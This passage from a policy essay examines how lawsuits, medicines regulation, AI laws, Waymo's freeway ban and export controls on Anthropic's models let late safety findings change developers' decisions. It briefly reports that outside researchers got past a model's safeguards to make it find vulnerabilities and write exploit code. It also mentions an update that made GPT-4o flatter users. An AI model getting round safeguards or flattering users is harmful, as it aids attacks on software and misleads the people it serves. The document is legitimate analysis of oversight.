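In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company cited news reports and feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. It did not cite the lawsuits, but a company defending itself in court has good reason not to credit the people suing it. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the ban to both the lawsuits and growing pressure from lawmakers. The senators' bill came only a day earlier, so it is unlikely to have been the main cause, but the company may have known it was coming.

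The lawsuits probably mattered, because they drew public attention to the deaths and gave regulators and reporters something specific to ask about. For the same reason, their separate effect is almost impossible to measure. If the press had reported the same deaths without any lawsuit, the company might have taken the same steps more slowly, or taken smaller steps.

Character.AI gave up a lot with the second change, which removed the main thing minors came for, because minors made up about 10% of its 20 million users. Child-safety advocates praised the decision. But Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) notes questions about how the company would verify ages, and the ban doesn't protect a minor who passes as an adult. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists the restriction as in force since 25 November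 2025, though this doesn't show how well it works.

OpenAI made a smaller change under similar pressure. In autumn 2025, while facing a lawsuit that alleged ChatGPT had contributed to a teenager's suicide, it updated ChatGPT to respond better to users in distress, according to *Inside Character.AI and OpenAI's policy changes to protect younger and vulnerable users*. At the same time, it confirmed that it would let adults generate erotic content, a change it had put off when participants in its survey asked for it.

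The lawsuit was only one of OpenAI's reasons to hurry. After the sycophancy problem in the spring, the company had already said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and that this use would become a larger part of its safety work. The update is as consistent with that plan as with a response to the lawsuit.

In October 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reported that Character.AI was bankrupt. The company had faced several lawsuits over the deaths of minors, but it had also struggled to earn enough revenue and had given up a tenth of its users the year before. The lawsuits may have helped end the company as well as change its product, though the business might have failed without them.

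## Legal powers that make late findings count

Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chats, and OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, but each company made the decision itself and could have waited despite the complaints. A developer that needs an official's permission is less free to ignore a late finding, because the official can act on it if the developer doesn't.

In the earlier invented example, a legal duty to respond tripled the chance that a late finding would change a decision. A veto that made action just as likely would also raise that chance to 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.162.

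A veto may also influence plans long before anyone uses it. Project developers facing an environmental assessment seem to improve their plans in advance for this reason, but researchers rarely see the original versions. Researchers do see them in European medicines regulation, because companies can send their plans to the regulator years before it decides whether to approve a drug.

### Advice before a medicine is approved

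The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses new medicines for the European Union. At any point in development, a company can ask it for scientific advice, such as whether a planned trial would produce acceptable evidence. *Scientific advice and its impact on marketing authorisation application reviews* (Regnström, 2017) describes how a working party of up to 36 experts and a chair prepares the answer within 70 days, and how the committee that will later judge the medicine approves it. The advice reflects the standards the committee expects to apply, but it isn't legally binding.

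The agency also cannot block a trial it considers badly designed, because national authorities authorise trials, as *Regulatory pathways and guidelines for nanotechnology-enabled health products* points out. The agency's main power comes at the end, when it can recommend refusing the medicine.

In *Impact of scientific advice from the European Medicines Agency*, Hofer, Jakobsson, Zafiropoulos and colleagues (2015) studied 118 applications from 2008 to 2012. They checked the main measure of benefit, the treatment given to the comparison group, and the statistical method in the plans for pivotal trials, the large trials meant to prove that a medicine works. The agency had judged 79 of the 118 plans (67%) unacceptable. Companies changed 50 of those 79 (63%) to follow the advice.

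| Agency's view of the original plan | What the company did | Applications | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Followed the advice | 38 | 32 (84%) |
| Unacceptable | Changed the plan as advised | 50 | 43 (86%) |
| Unacceptable | Did not follow the advice | 29 | 12 (41%) |

The one application missing from the table came from a company that abandoned a measure the agency had accepted, and won approval anyway. Applications that followed the advice also took less time, averaging 367 days compared with 428, and received about half as many major objections.

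The 63% is high compared with the reviews at Stanford and the AI conference, where at most a quarter of the cases examined showed a concrete change. The veto can't account for the whole gap, because a trial's comparison treatment is a much more specific thing to change than a risk to society. But the medicines figure is based on better evidence than most, since Hofer and colleagues could compare what a company first proposed with what it eventually did.

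They also recorded whether the advice came before the pivotal trials or while they were running.

| When the company got advice | Followed it | Approved if followed | Approved if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pivotal trials | 70 of 90 (78%) | 59 of 70 (84%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| During the pivotal trials | 18 of 28 (64%) | 16 of 18 (89%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |

Companies followed late advice somewhat less often, as expected once a trial is under way and expensive to alter. But the second row covers only 28 applications, so the difference could easily be chance, and "followed" includes plans that needed no change. Most companies still followed the advice at the later stage, and those that didn't were usually refused.

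### Would these companies have succeeded anyway?

Asking for advice seems to make little difference by itself. Regnström's slides summarise a 2010 study by Regnström and colleagues of 188 applications decided between 2004 and 2007, 59 of which had received advice on the same three features. The odds of approval (approvals divided by failures) were almost identical with and without advice, at a ratio of 0.96. Compared with companies that had never asked, the odds were about 15 times as high for companies that followed the advice and about a sixth as high for those that didn't. The estimate of 15 is very imprecise, with a margin of error from 2 to 111.

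The later data look similar. Hofer and colleagues' figures imply approval rates of 74% for applications with advice and 70% for those without.

Companies that ask for advice may have harder cases. *A Decade of Marketing Authorization Applications of Anticancer Drugs* found that 78 applicants had sought advice and 18 had not. Most of the medicines from the 18 were not new in their class, so their makers could copy an approach the agency had already accepted. If advice tends to go to riskier projects, comparing companies that sought it with those that did not will understate its value.

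Company size could have the opposite effect. In the 2010 study, large companies followed the advice in 84% of cases and small ones in 25%. Large companies also won approval more often, perhaps because they had more money and experience. Following the advice still predicted approval after the researchers adjusted for size, but they couldn't adjust for everything. For example, a small company that ignores a request for a bigger trial may be short of money, and its medicine may be weaker.

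*EMA Says Complying With its Scientific Advice Raises Likelihood of Approval* (Mezher, 2015) reports that EMA staff wrote the 2015 study and that the agency charges for the advice. More importantly, the committee that approves the advice also judges the application, so a high approval rate partly means that the committee agreed with itself. This circularity is a serious problem for showing that advice leads to better medicines. It matters less for showing that advice influences companies, since they presumably changed their plans because they knew who would judge them.

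In *EMA's opaque advice to drug companies* (2018), the French journal Prescrire argues that the agency should set standards through detailed public guidelines instead of confidential, tailored advice. A regulator that has helped to design a trial may find it awkward to reject the result. Secrecy also keeps other outsiders from seeing what the company first proposed. Patients do take part in the advice. In *The Added Value of Patient Engagement in Early Dialogue at EMA*, Murphy, Bere and colleagues consider the patients' contribution well demonstrated but acknowledge continuing requests for evidence of its impact.

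No one has tried giving the same advice to companies that don't need approval. Still, it is hard to believe that 50 companies would have redesigned expensive trials on the advice of an agency with no say over their products. The advice often came fairly late in development, though still before the approval decision that gave it force. In 2016, 56% of requests concerned medicines in phase III, normally the last round of trials before an application.

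### Duties to disclose and powers to stop

Current AI law mostly requires developers to publish and report information. Few officials can stop a frontier model, and no law described here requires a developer to get approval before releasing one.

The EU AI Act comes closest to giving late findings legal force. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, so officials can learn about the model before it is finished. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that doesn't comply. The Act made these powers enforceable from August 2026, so there is little record of their use yet.

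The Act's Code of Practice is voluntary. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified outsiders test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable tester is available. This gives testers a better claim to access, including the 20 business days that the code treats as appropriate, but no vote on whether the model is released.

| Law | What outsiders receive | Power over a model |
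|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notification, information, and access for official evaluators | The Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks and model reports; incident reports within 15 days | Fines, but no approval gate |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours | Fines, but no approval gate |
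| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar disclosures, with annual independent audits from 2028 | No approval gate |

California's law requires large developers to disclose how involved outside evaluators were in assessing a new model. It also penalises a developer for breaking its own published framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But the developer writes the framework and can revise it.

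Fines are small compared with the money at stake. New York's law applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the fine for a first violation can be up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company that expected a month's delay to cost more than $1 million might choose to pay the fine instead, although it would also have to consider its reputation and possible lawsuits.

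Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with a legal role should be harder to dismiss than an advocacy group. But developers now release models every few weeks, so an annual audit will often examine decisions about models that the company has already replaced. The audit may have the most influence on the company's procedures for its next model.

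Disclosure can still lead to a change by giving journalists, courts and customers specific information they would otherwise lack. They can then put pressure on the developer, though the decision remains the developer's.

### California's freeway order

In California, a company needs one permit to test self-driving cars with a human driver, another to test them without one, and a third to offer them to the public. According to a California State Assembly document, 36 companies have the first permit, six have received the second, and three have received the third. Cruise has lost its permits to test cars without a driver and to offer them to the public.

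On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. ABC News's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the company off the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety".

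Waymo had already paused freeway rides in several cities in May to improve how its cars handled construction zones, then resumed them. The department said the Route 101 incident happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

The order put the burden of proof on Waymo. Before its cars can return to the freeways, the company must show that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Amsterdam had to meet a similar requirement with Smart Check. Without such a requirement, critics have to prove that a system is dangerous while it keeps running.

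Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes how the department could act within six days because it only had to change an existing permit. The department could also leave the cars on city streets. The effect reached beyond the department's authority because Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

Waymo noted that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. That figure is an average over all kinds of driving, so it is weak evidence about the risk to road workers behind a barrier. But if passengers switch to ordinary cars, the ban could cause some crashes as well as prevent others. A power to refuse allows a late finding to change a decision, whether or not the refusal makes people safer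 overall.

Approval can also be slow. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid driverless rides, approved a Waymo filing on 14 August 2026, six and a half months after the company first submitted it (CPUC, 2026).

### Eighteen days of export controls

The American government has no equivalent permit for language models. In June 2026 it used export controls instead. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality.

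The order came after outside researchers at Amazon got past Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could do the same. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

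Fortune (2026) reported that officials let a group of American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June, while Fable stayed restricted. They lifted the remaining controls on Fable on 30 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

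*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. If that report is right, it is unusually direct evidence that legal power can matter more than timing, because the company responded differently to a request and an order within a very short time, and the model had already been released in both cases.

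The episode doesn't show that the order was wise. A senior official quoted by Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blamed the order on the company's response to the vulnerabilities. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding and said the directive had not specified the security concern. If the company's tests were right, the government cut off every user over something that weaker models could already do. A veto makes a late finding more likely to change a decision, whether the finding is minor or serious.

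The controls may also have affected earlier stages. Anthropic promised to give government testers expanded access to its most capable models and their safeguards before broad release, which ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* presents as part of the resolution. Anthropic later showed Mythos 5.1 to American testers but not to Britain's AISI, which fits the idea that early access goes to those who can block a release. But Anthropic had already worked with American testers for nearly two years, so some of that access would probably have continued without the controls.

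### A request that OpenAI accepted

OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, without being ordered to. CNN's *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request* (2026) reported on 26 June that the White House had asked the company to restrict the model to a small number of approved partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

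The request was not part of a formal approval process. An executive order signed on 2 June had invited developers to submit advanced models for review up to a month before release, but participation was voluntary and officials had not yet set up the framework. But OpenAI could see what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, and it agreed to the limits as a step towards a public launch.

OpenAI also objected, saying that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* quotes the announcement. Delay harms those people, even when a developer exaggerates the harm.

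Brad Carson, who heads a political group that supports AI safety, told CNN that governments may properly recall dangerous models, but called the approach to Fable "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Those faults also make a late veto less likely to improve early work. Drug companies can redesign a trial in advance because the EMA tells them what evidence it will want. An AI developer that doesn't know which agency will intervene, or on what grounds, can't prepare in the same way. It may put more effort into its relations with officials than into its safeguards.

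### Amodei's proposal

When the government took Fable offline, Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require frontier developers to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

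These powers would apply earlier than most of those used in 2026. Officials who block a training run before it starts would meet less resistance, because the developer would not yet have spent most of the money. But they would have to rely on forecasts and on tests of smaller or older models, and would face Collingridge's problem of acting before the harms are clear. Evaluators inside the company could reduce that problem by following the work as it happens, but they could also become too close to the people they assess. Prescrire has a similar fear about confidential advice on medicines.

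A wait of 60 to 90 days contains roughly 43 to 64 weekdays, at least twice the 20-day standard for outside tests. Unlike testing just before a public launch, it would begin before the model did its most consequential internal work. OpenAI's complaint about keeping tools from users applies less directly here, because a developer could in principle release a model during the wait. The wait would mainly slow the developer's own research. Competitors in any country without such a rule could use those months to catch up.

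*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic is among the leaders and a compulsory wait could make it harder for a fast-moving rival to overtake. Large companies can also afford permanent evaluators more easily than small ones. But a rule triggered by a much stronger model would apply first to the leading developers, including Anthropic.

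If developers decide whether a model is "much stronger", they can avoid the wait by describing a large advance as a modest one. If officials decide without a published test, developers could face the same uncertainty as in June.
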